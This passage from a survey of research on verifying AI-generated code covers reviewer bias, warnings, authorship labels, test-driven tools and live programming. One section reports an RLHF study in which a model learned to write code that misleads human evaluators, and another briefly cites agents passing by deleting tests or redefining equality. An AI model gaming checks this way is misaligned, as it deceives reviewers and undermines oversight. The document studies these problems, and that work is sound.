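Surface features can also influence a reviewing model. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how models' verdicts changed after edits that don't affect what a program does, such as adding the comment "correct code" at the top. With that comment, GPT-4o accepted 92.2% of right Python solutions instead of 84.7%, and 49.0% of wrong ones instead of 36.9%. Its ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones hardly changed (*d′* was 1.4 in both cases), but its bias towards accepting solutions doubled from −0.35 to −0.70. An uninformative "Looks good" label might affect a person in the same way.

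A comment that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, reducing GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Python solutions to 60.5%. All six models that Moon and colleagues tested were susceptible to such changes, and asking for test cases before the verdict did not solve the problem. These models are now old, but the finding matters for any tool that reviews AI-written code, because that code can include reassuring comments.

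### Current reviewers and plausible patches

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested much newer reviewers on harder material. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written patches for Django, a web framework, and could read the whole project and run their own tests. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench tests, but the researchers judged only 35 right and 55 wrong, mostly because the wrong ones failed stricter tests. Each model worked at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

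| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low / medium / high effort | Right patches rejected, low / medium / high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

These reviewers rarely rejected correct code, unlike the models in Jin and Chen's study, but even at the best setting they accepted 45% of the incorrect patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that a sixth of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are incorrect. If a team's incoming patches had the same error rate, merging only those that Opus accepts at medium effort, rather than all of them, would raise the share of merged patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

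The miss rates exaggerate how unreliable the models are on everyday code, because the study used only wrong patches that had already passed one set of tests. The labels are also debatable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. The report clearly required it for only 6, and Opus at medium effort accepted one of those. An AI model made these classifications, and no human checked them. Of the 27 false alarms, 18 described a real defect that the project's official repair also has. Two of the researchers work for a company whose product relies on an AI reviewer, though their results do little to promote one.

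In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect in its feedback but still passed the patch. A developer who read that feedback would know where to look. This is a reason to show developers the written review, not just the verdict. No study has yet measured how many more wrong patches people catch with reviews from models of this generation.

Some faults cannot be detected by any reviewer who has only the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests on five functions, each with one planted bug. The detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. One function used the wrong method to interpolate between rates. In all five reviews of that function, the AI reviewer questioned whether the data were sorted and then declared the code correct.

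### Code that learns to pass inspection

Reviewing becomes harder if training teaches models to write code that looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had judged programs by trying two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded a small model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs.

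After the model's training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the share of programs that were correct barely rose. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students' false acceptance rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The model had learned to write partly wrong programs that passed simple tests. Its code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

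In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this shows about normal training. They found that the training software had cut short about a third of the programming problems before the model saw them, and had limited the length of its answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. A parallel experiment on reading comprehension had similar faults. When they fixed those faults and used a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of making it more misleading. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with people. The finding that the students made errors therefore still holds, but the cause of those errors is uncertain, and the size of the effect is a poor guide to current models.

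The same incentive applies to critics, since CriticGPT learned from people's ratings and could in principle have learned to write critiques that merely sound expert. The planted bugs limit this, because a rater who knows about the bug can see whether a critique mentions it. But they don't help raters check the critique's other comments, and McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT's rate of nitpicks and invented bugs was still "quite high".

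## Whether warnings and authorship labels change what developers accept

Warnings that AI suggestions may be insecure and labels marking code as AI-written are easy to add because they can use the same wording every time. But unlike a useful review, which has to be written afresh for each piece of code, they don't show the developer what is wrong.

### A warning beside an insecure suggestion

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested warnings in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*. They asked 76 freelance developers to write code that stores users' passwords. A sound program stores only a *hash*, a scrambled version of the password that is hard to reverse. It computes the hash with a deliberately slow function such as bcrypt and adds a random *salt*, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. A well-known wrong answer is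 MD5, an old hash function so fast that anyone who steals the database can try huge numbers of guesses.

Three of the experiment's four conditions included an imitation of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5. The researchers tested prompts about security, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and password guidelines from OWASP (a non-profit that publishes security advice) and NIST (the US standards agency). These interventions made developers more aware of security. Yet 32% of those warned about the insecure recommendations still accepted weak code. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and many were confident that it was.

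The 32% is a rough figure. If the four groups were equal in size and only one received the notice, it represents six of 19 people, and the true rate could be from about 15% to 54%. Because the manipulated assistant's suggestion was insecure, the experiment can't show whether the same warning would make people reject good suggestions too.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, give a one-sentence summary of the experiment that credits security prompts and guidelines, but not warnings, with reducing the use of insecure code. This is thin evidence that warnings did worse, but they plausibly would. A developer who believes that MD5 is secure can take a warning about insecure AI code seriously and still judge an MD5 suggestion safe. A guideline that names acceptable functions directly contradicts that belief.

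### What a specific instruction does

*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by an overlapping team, tested the effect of short instructions. The researchers gave 80 freelance developers a similar password task and randomly assigned 20 to each of four groups. One group was asked to use an AI tool of their choice, one was asked to store the password securely, one was asked to do both, and one received neither request. The researchers did not manipulate the AI tools.

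The researchers scored each program from 0 to 7, with points for measures such as salting and a slow enough hash function. A score of 6 met the industry standard. The counts below come from the scores they list for each participant.

| Extra instruction | First version met the industry standard | Researchers asked for a revision because passwords were unprotected | Average score of first version |
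|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 1.3 |
| Use an AI tool | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Store the password securely | 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 4.0 |
| Both | 9 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3.3 |

Both groups with the security instruction scored significantly higher than both groups without it. The instruction also worked after people had written their programs. The researchers asked 32 people in the first two groups to revise theirs, and 16 of them then met the industry standard. Evidently many of these developers could protect passwords, or find out how, but had not treated it as part of the job.

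Half of the people who had the security instruction from the start still did not meet the standard. The word "securely" gives a goal but no method, so it can't correct a mistaken belief about what is secure. Six participants declined to revise their programs when asked, and several believed the passwords were already protected. Three called the passwords "encrypted" when the program had only converted them to Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. These people resemble the developers who accepted MD5 despite the notice.

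People who receive a secure recommendation don't always follow it either. In a smaller lab study with 21 students, reported in the same paper, ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to one participant and supplied secure code. The student had trouble importing the library, said they couldn't add libraries, and asked for another way to hash a password. ChatGPT then supplied a fast hash without a salt, and the student used it. Another student, who had no security instruction, received several suggestions, including bcrypt, and adopted all of them except bcrypt.

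Yardim and colleagues also report that, among participants given both instructions, those who used AI scored higher than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that AI helped, because participants chose whether to follow the AI instruction. Six of the seven who ignored it also left passwords unprotected, so they may have paid less attention to the instructions in general.

The two experiments suggest that a security requirement should be in the task before the AI starts work. They don't directly compare instructions with warnings, because they used different assistants, and an instruction given in advance changes what people write, while a warning is supposed to change how they judge something already written. Developers seem unlikely to add a security requirement on their own. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals about security and then watched them code with an AI assistant.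 None included a security requirement in the first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant vulnerabilities.

Such a requirement can influence the AI as well as the developer. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes 400 web applications built by two AI coding tools. Adding a fixed paragraph of security requirements to the prompt reduced reported security findings in the code itself by about a third. The added paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside packages that the applications declared, which brought in more known high-severity problems, so someone still has to check the result.

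### Labels that invite scrutiny

Unlike a warning, a label saying that AI wrote the code doesn't imply that anything is wrong, but it may still lead people to check more carefully. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 people to check and repair code written by GitHub Copilot, and told only half of them where it came from. They tracked participants' eye movements and recorded their actions in the code editor. Participants who weren't told often failed to recognise that the code was AI-generated.

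The informed group did better at validating and repairing the code, but they also had a higher workload and relied more on Copilot while making repairs. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), another paper on the same experiment, reports that the informed developers paid more attention to the comments that had served as Copilot's prompts, which state what the code was meant to do. They also used search and navigation tools more often (4.6 times against 2.8 on average), but this difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.078).

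This is the most encouraging result for labels, but it comes from about 14 people per group. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for a single sentence about authorship. The code was also buggy, so the experiment couldn't test whether extra suspicion does harm when the code is correct.

A much larger experiment by Singh and colleagues included both correct and incorrect code. According to a survey paper by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers each decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Singh and colleagues varied the code's complexity and whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

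That pattern fits the argument about quick checking, since a label doesn't make complex code any quicker to check. The experiment found no label effect, but even a study of this size could have missed a small one. Still, it comes closest to measuring whether a label helps people reject wrong code without also rejecting correct code, which is the most important question here.

### Ratings of the code and its author

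Butler and colleagues tested a similar label with 447 Microsoft engineers as reviewers, but measured ratings instead of acceptance. Each piece of code came with a message that either AI had helped to generate it or no AI had been used. The page also showed the supposed author's job title, either Level 1 Engineer or Principal Engineer. The researchers shuffled these details so that the same code appeared under every combination.

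Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. The estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 standard deviations, and the 95% interval, from −0.13 to +0.06, rules out a large penalty.

Job titles did affect ratings. Engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure, by between 0.12 and 0.18 standard deviations, when a junior engineer had supposedly written it. Information about an author can therefore change how professionals judge the same code. The number of comments engineers left didn't change with the author's supposed seniority.

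Some engineers may have missed the sentence about AI, but others clearly noticed it. In optional written feedback, they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses about code labelled as AI-assisted and in 7 of 236 responses about the rest. The study counted reviewers' comments but did not score whether they identified the planted bugs, so a reviewer who read AI-assisted code more carefully but rated it the same would look unaffected by the label.

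### Changing one's mind after learning the author

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) looked for bias by asking people to choose twice. The study analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals, who each saw four real vulnerabilities in Java programs. In one, an attacker could make a program that unpacks archives write to a neighbouring directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`.

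For each vulnerability, the experiment went as follows:

1. Participants compared two patches, knowing only that both compiled and passed the relevant tests.
2. They chose the better one and explained why.
3. The researchers told them that a human had written one patch and an AI the other. This was false, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written them all.
4. Participants chose again.

The researchers attributed the chosen patch to the human in half of the rounds and to the AI in the other half, so that they could separate a preference for human work from ordinary changes of mind. Participants tended to switch towards the patch they believed a human had written, and some gave that as their reason. But most ignored the authorship information. Their original choices depended more on whether a patch seemed correct, made clear how it fixed the vulnerability, preserved the program's behaviour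 and looked easy to apply.

The procedure probably exaggerates how much a label matters in everyday work, because telling participants who wrote each patch and immediately asking them to choose again suggests that the information should matter. The researchers had also checked by hand that every patch could fix its vulnerability without changing the program's other behaviour. Switching therefore shows a preference about authors, but not whether the label made anyone's judgement more or less accurate.

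### Why the results differ

Butler and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments that found a penalty for AI. Before today's language models existed, Huang and colleagues showed students patches labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine. Gai and colleagues studied reviewers at a large Chinese technology company. The labels and outcomes vary considerably across these experiments and the newer studies.

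| Study | What the label said | What the researchers measured | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A machine wrote the patch | Acceptance | Students accepted fewer patches |
| Tang and colleagues | AI wrote the code | Effort and success at repair | More effort, better repairs |
| Gai and colleagues | An engineer used AI | Ratings of the engineer | Lower ratings from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI |
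| Singh and colleagues | An AI wrote the revision | Acceptance of right and wrong code | None supported |
| Butler and colleagues | AI assisted an engineer | Ratings and number of comments | None detected |
| Iannone and colleagues | AI wrote one of two patches | Choice between working patches | Some switching to the "human" patch |

Much of the disagreement disappears when effort, acceptance and preference between patches are treated as separate outcomes. People can work harder on AI-labelled code, as Tang and colleagues found, and still accept it as often. A mild preference for human authors can decide a choice between two working patches, because little else separates them, but may have no visible effect when someone judges a single revision on its merits.

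Familiarity with AI probably explains part of the remaining difference between the two studies. In Gai and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who hadn't adopted AI rated AI-assisted engineers 0.46 standard deviations lower, while the 41% who had adopted it rated them only 0.02 lower. In Butler and colleagues' study at Microsoft, 97.8% of participants said they used AI to generate code. If adopters and non-adopters there applied the same penalties, the average would be about 0.03 standard deviations, too small for the study to detect.

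This calculation is rough because the two studies defined AI use differently. Reviewers also chose whether to adopt AI, and those who already thought well of it were presumably more likely to adopt it, so giving AI tools to sceptical reviewers might not change their ratings. Schilke and Reimann ran thirteen experiments on tasks from analytics to creative writing and found that people who favoured technology penalised AI use less but still penalised it.

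The wording of the labels is another possible explanation. Butler and colleagues' label left a named engineer responsible for the code, while Huang and colleagues' label presented the machine as the sole author. Practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey cared about this difference, and were twice as likely to cite unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review when the code was AI-authored (29.3% against 14.6%). An experiment could separate the effects of wording and familiarity by showing frequent and infrequent AI users the same code under each kind of label.

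As AI use spreads, an AI label becomes less informative, even to an unbiased reader. Suppose 20% of AI-written changes and 10% of human-written ones are faulty. If AI writes half of all changes, 15% are faulty overall, so learning that AI wrote one raises its estimated risk from 15% to 20%. If AI writes 95% of changes, the label raises the estimate only from 19.5% to 20%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. It recommends linking labels to more useful records, such as what people later modified, and judging the labels by whether reviewers behave differently and make more repairs.

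## Whether tests and live execution work better than a verdict

Most developers check AI-generated code by running it, but a warning or an authorship label gives them nothing to run. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, only 25% of developers said they read every line of the code thoroughly before running it.

Running `open_safe` on an ordinary file reveals nothing wrong, though. A run is useful only if the input can expose a problem and the developer can see what the code does with it. The research tool TiCoder finds inputs worth asking the developer about, and another, LEAP, shows the values a program computes as it runs.

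### One question about duplicates

TiCoder deals with requests that have more than one reasonable meaning. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, introduced the method, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, later tried it with people. It works as follows:

1. The developer describes a function in plain English.
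2. A language model writes several candidate programs. It also writes tests, each with an input and an expected output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It shows the developer the test that splits the candidates most evenly.
5. The developer says whether the expected output is right, wrong or undefined (meaning that the function was never supposed to handle that input). In another version, the developer supplies the right output.
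6. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then returns to step 4 with the tests that are left.

After a set number of questions, the developer gets the remaining programs and the approved tests, and can keep the tests in the project to check later changes.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The request doesn't say what to do with duplicates, so a model might write any of these three programs (the candidates are invented, but the inputs are Lahiri's):

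| Candidate | Result for `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]` | Result for `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` |
|---|---|---|
| A: one copy of each shared element | `[2,3]` | `[2]` |
| B: every element of the first list that is also in the second | `[2,3]` | `[2,2]` |
| C: as many copies as both lists contain | `[2,3]` | `[2,2]` |

All the candidates return the same result for the first pair of lists, so only the second pair can separate them. If the developer says that `[2,2]` is wrong, that rules out B and C, leaving only A. This settles how the function treats duplicates without the developer having to read any code. If the developer says that `[2,2]` is right, B and C remain, and TiCoder needs another input to choose between them, such as `[1,2,2]` and `[2,3]`.

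TiCoder ranks tests by a simple score:

score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group,

where one group contains the candidates that pass the test and the other those that fail it. The first test scores 0/3 = 0 and the second scores 1/2. A test with a score of 1 eliminates half of the candidates whether the developer accepts or rejects it.

This is essentially the function `common` from Kaufman and Murali's experiment, in which 90% of programmers accepted an assertion that fails on the second pair of lists. The programmers had to think of a list with a repeated element themselves, whereas TiCoder would have shown them one.

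The ranking of tests depends on disagreement between candidates. Suppose every candidate for `open_safe` compares only the first characters of the path. They would all accept `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, so a test with that path would score 0 and come last. The test would rank higher if just one candidate resolved the path, but the model would still have to write the test.

A high-scoring test doesn't always make a useful question either. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a function that divides by the length of a list. The top-ranked test used an empty list, on which 8 candidates passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, giving a score of 8/11 = 0.73. The function makes no sense for an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", which eliminates no candidates.

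### Choosing among five programs

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people, six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri's article describes them all as professional developers. Each person worked on three short Python problems, using a different assistant for each, with up to 15 minutes per problem. For a given problem, all participants saw the same five candidate solutions, four faulty ones from GPT-3.5 and one correct one. They could run the candidates but not edit them, and had to say which one was correct, if any.

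The first assistant showed all five candidates. The second asked participants to confirm or reject the expected outputs of two tests, and the third asked them to supply the outputs. Both then removed the candidates that contradicted those answers.

| | All five candidates | Confirm or reject two outputs | Supply two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
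| Workload, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence, out of 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% is not. Workload fell significantly with both versions of TiCoder. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, so there is no firm evidence that the questions added or saved time.

The percentages are based on very few attempts. The design specified 15 attempts with each assistant, but the reported averages are more consistent with 15, 13 and 17, which would mean 6, 11 and 11 correct evaluations.

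Some of the improvement came from making the task easier. Correct answers to the two questions removed one or two faulty candidates, which raised the chance of guessing right from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That increase is much too small to explain the whole improvement, but participants also had fewer programs to read and two tests they could reuse. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most. It also can't show how often people would pick a wrong program when all the candidates are faulty, because every set contained a correct one.

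The two versions of TiCoder led to different mistakes. One problem asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for `[1,2,4,6]` is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the expected output confirmed it, but half of those who had to supply the output typed 3. If the model had proposed 3, some people might have confirmed that too. On another problem, however, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who saw them rejected them.

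If the developer answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every program that handles the input correctly. The developer must then choose among faulty programs, all of which pass a test they approved. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that people can skip a question.

They also simulated a user who never makes mistakes. On a set of 427 basic Python problems, GPT-4's program was correct 67.1% of the time without questions, 81.6% after one question and 83.7% after five. These figures are an upper bound for real users. Questions cannot help when all the candidates are wrong, and even with 100 candidates per problem, GPT-4 produced no correct program for about 13% of the problems.

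### Seeing values while editing

In *live programming*, the editor runs a program continuously and shows the computed values beside each line. The values update when the programmer changes a line. Someone checking candidate B on the lists `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` would see the result grow from `[2]` to `[2,2]` without adding any print statements.

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, combined this kind of display with an AI assistant in a Python editor called LEAP. The assistant offers five suggestions at a time. Clicking one inserts it into the program and immediately shows its values, so the user can switch quickly between suggestions and compare what they do.

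The experiment had 17 participants, 15 of them students. Eight used LEAP with live values. The other nine used the same editor without live values, but could press a button to run the code and add print statements. Both groups could therefore see what the code did, and the study compares an easier way of doing so with a more laborious one.

Everyone did two *fixed* tasks, with ten minutes for each and the same five suggestions for all participants:

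- **Bigram:** find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, and choose the alphabetically first pair if there is a tie. None of the suggestions was right.
- **Pandas:** calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, filling in missing values. Two of the suggestions were right.

Each participant also did one of two *open* tasks, which had no time limit and let them ask the assistant for whatever they wanted. One task was to apply a set of rewriting rules to a text, and the other was to draw a chart. These tasks are closer to ordinary work, but participants saw different suggestions, and Ferdowsi and colleagues counted over-reliance and under-reliance only on the fixed tasks.

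| | With live values (8 people) | Without live values (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on Bigram: submitted a wrong program without noticing | 0 | 3 |
| Under-reliance on Pandas: ran out of time while still checking | 0 | 3 |

The paper concludes that live programming prevents both problems, but these counts are too small to support so strong a conclusion. With groups of this size, a split of three failures to none has a p-value of 0.206 on each task. The six failures came from five people, and comparing five of nine people with none of eight would give a p-value of about 0.03. However, that comparison combines two different kinds of failure and was not part of the researchers' analysis.

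The "under-reliance" is also unusual because these three people tried to check correct code and were too slow, rather than rejecting it. A participant who found the fault in a suggestion but ran out of time while fixing it counted as a success.

Of the three people who failed the Bigram task, one never ran the code. The other two ran a single suggestion on the supplied text and didn't notice that two pairs of letters were equally common. One of them had also relied on a comment that wrongly said the code resolved ties alphabetically. Of the eight people with live values, five noticed the tie by looking at intermediate values, and the other three found the problem by reading the code or trying their own tests.

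On the Pandas task, participants with live values spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel where they could read the suggestions, compared with 30% for the others (p = 0.02). They also rated the workload lower on four of five measures. Neither difference was significant on the Bigram task. Participants with live values rated themselves slightly less successful on Bigram, though not significantly, and Ferdowsi and colleagues think the lower ratings came from people who had found the fault but ran out of time trying to repair it.

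Participants treated Pandas as a one-off calculation that only had to work on the table in front of them. For code like that, seeing the right result on one input is almost enough. But `open_safe` has to work for any path, and live values would expose its fault only if someone entered a path with two dots.

### Checks compared with verdicts and explanations

These results fit the cost-benefit account of checking, in which people check more when checking takes less effort. They don't show that an easy check works better than a verdict, because neither experiment included a verdict. TiCoder's users did better than people who received five programs and no help, but a score beside each program, or a critique describing the faults, might also have helped those people.

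A fair comparison would use the same fault for every group. One group could see only the verdict "Incorrect", a second only the input `/safedir/../etc/passwd` and the fact that the function opens the file, and a third both. The code would need to be right in half of the cases, and the verdict sometimes wrong. The second group would have to decide for themselves whether the behaviour was acceptable, a skill that a verdict might replace.

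*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest existing comparison. Its system translates a program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules. A language model then compares the English version with the original request, highlights lines that may not match, and generates questions about what the user intended. These highlights and questions are explanatory signals.

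Four experienced programmers and four people with little programming experience compared the system with TiCoder's tests, clarifying questions asked before any code existed, and comments they could edit. There were eight tasks, and each person used every method on two of them. The documentation led to more correct final programs than the tests did, and participants found it less laborious, although it slowed them down on short tasks.

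This is weak evidence against a simple rule that tests work better than explanations. Each method had only 16 attempts. The outcome was whether the program worked after an AI had repaired it, which doesn't show whether users could tell right code from wrong. The documentation method also let users state missing requirements in their own words and ran additional automatic checks, while TiCoder's users could only accept or reject tests.

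Yuan and colleagues also examined about 200 bugs from each of two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. More than 80% were visible in the English documentation, and unclear requests were the largest source of those, at 44% to 47%. The ambiguity that TiCoder addresses therefore still causes many bugs in code from much newer models. However, the highlights were far from perfect, and only 55% to 66% of the system's questions led to a code change when the researchers ran it with simulated users.

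### Missing tests and wrong tests

A test covers only the input it uses. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, five randomly chosen inputs will all miss it about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). Well-chosen inputs are more likely to catch it, but a person or a tool has to come up with them.

Even the tests of established projects are incomplete. *SWE-Proof* (2026) took AI-written patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench benchmark, and searched for new tests that each patch failed but the reference repair passed. It found such tests for 26.8% of the patches. Some of these patches may still be acceptable, since the reference repair is the only standard these tests use.

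Tests that AI agents write for their own code vary widely in quality. In *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), the share of new test files with strong checks of the program's output ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) is more favourable, finding that agents write weak assertions, such as one that only checks that a result exists, only slightly more often than people do. The two results are compatible if agents often leave out assertions but write reasonable ones when they include them. If the tests have no assertions, "4 of 4 tests passed" means only that the program didn't crash.

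Generated tests can also expect the wrong output. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that such a test can lead an agent to make the wrong repairs. A person who approves the test makes this worse, and Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that people will approve some of these tests.

Lahiri recommends going beyond individual tests to *specifications*, which are rules that every result must satisfy. A computer can sometimes prove that a program obeys such a rule for all possible inputs. But a rule can be incomplete too, even when expert reviewers have rated it "strong", as they did one specification for the shared-elements function. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. An automatic check then showed that a function that always returns an empty list would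 satisfy it, because it didn't require the result to include the shared elements. The experts had made much the same mistake as the programmers who judged the assertion for `common`, though with a more powerful kind of check.

### Changes that one test can't settle

The experiments with TiCoder and LEAP used self-contained problems. An AI agent may change dozens of files at once, and a developer who runs one function then learns little about whether the whole change is sound. Lahiri points out that TiCoder's method also takes a lot of computation for such changes, because it needs many complete versions of the code to compare.

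Passing tests are weaker evidence of correctness in larger programs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents did better on the tests they could see than on hidden tests that combined several features, and the gap widened as the amount of code grew. It also cites cases in which agents passed by deleting tests or by redefining what "equal" means in the program.

*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large change can fail even when nobody cheats. A team asks several agents to make slow operations run in the background without breaking existing programs. One agent makes the operation return a job number immediately, another keeps making callers wait for the result, and a third writes code that expects a notification when the job is done. Each part passes its own tests, but the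 parts don't work together. A TiCoder-style question about whether the call should return a result or a job number could help if someone asked it early enough. But that question concerns the design of the whole system, and no single function contains the answer.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping a shared record of what a project is meant to do, which code meets each requirement and what evidence supports it. They tested part of this with ten experienced researchers and developers, who reviewed summaries of agents' proposed changes in three text formats. The first grouped the facts by source, such as the request, the policy and the test summary. The second arranged the same facts in a cross-referenced list, and the third added the connections between the facts. Each person judged two cases in every format, giving 60 answers.

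| | Grouped by source | Cross-referenced list | List with connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct answers | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Approvals of a faulty change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mental demand, out of 100 (median) | 48.3 | 47.1 | 47.9 |

This is a null result. Both imperfect answers came from one person, who marked the evidence "adequate" because it was enough to *reject* the change. The label was supposed to mean enough to approve it. Judged by their reasons, all ten people answered every question correctly in every format.

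The test was too easy to reveal a difference. Someone had already condensed each change into five facts, which is much of a reviewer's work. Participants had also judged the same two cases in a pilot, and they saw them again in each format. Both changes needed correction, so this comparison couldn't show whether participants would reject sound changes. However, nobody had done so in the pilot, where half of the cases were sound.

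Before the comparison, the same ten people had used the full system for three days on their own projects. They said it helped them understand agents' changes more clearly and quickly. On a questionnaire, all ten agreed that it made the evidence easier to judge than their usual tool, but only four agreed that it made decisions faster, and none agreed that it reduced mental effort. When the researchers asked what else reviewers needed, all ten wanted to see the code changes themselves and evidence from running the code.

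One of the system's recorded reviews shows how a summary and a test can work together. The change covered 17 files of a quiz game, and one of its promises was that each question would have exactly three hints. The system linked this promise to the relevant code and noted that the program added hints if there were too few but didn't remove any if there were too many. A reviewer could test this by trying the game with two, three and four hints. The record narrowed 17 files to one promise that a person could check in minutes. However, the tests had not yet run, and the system kept the approve button disabled.
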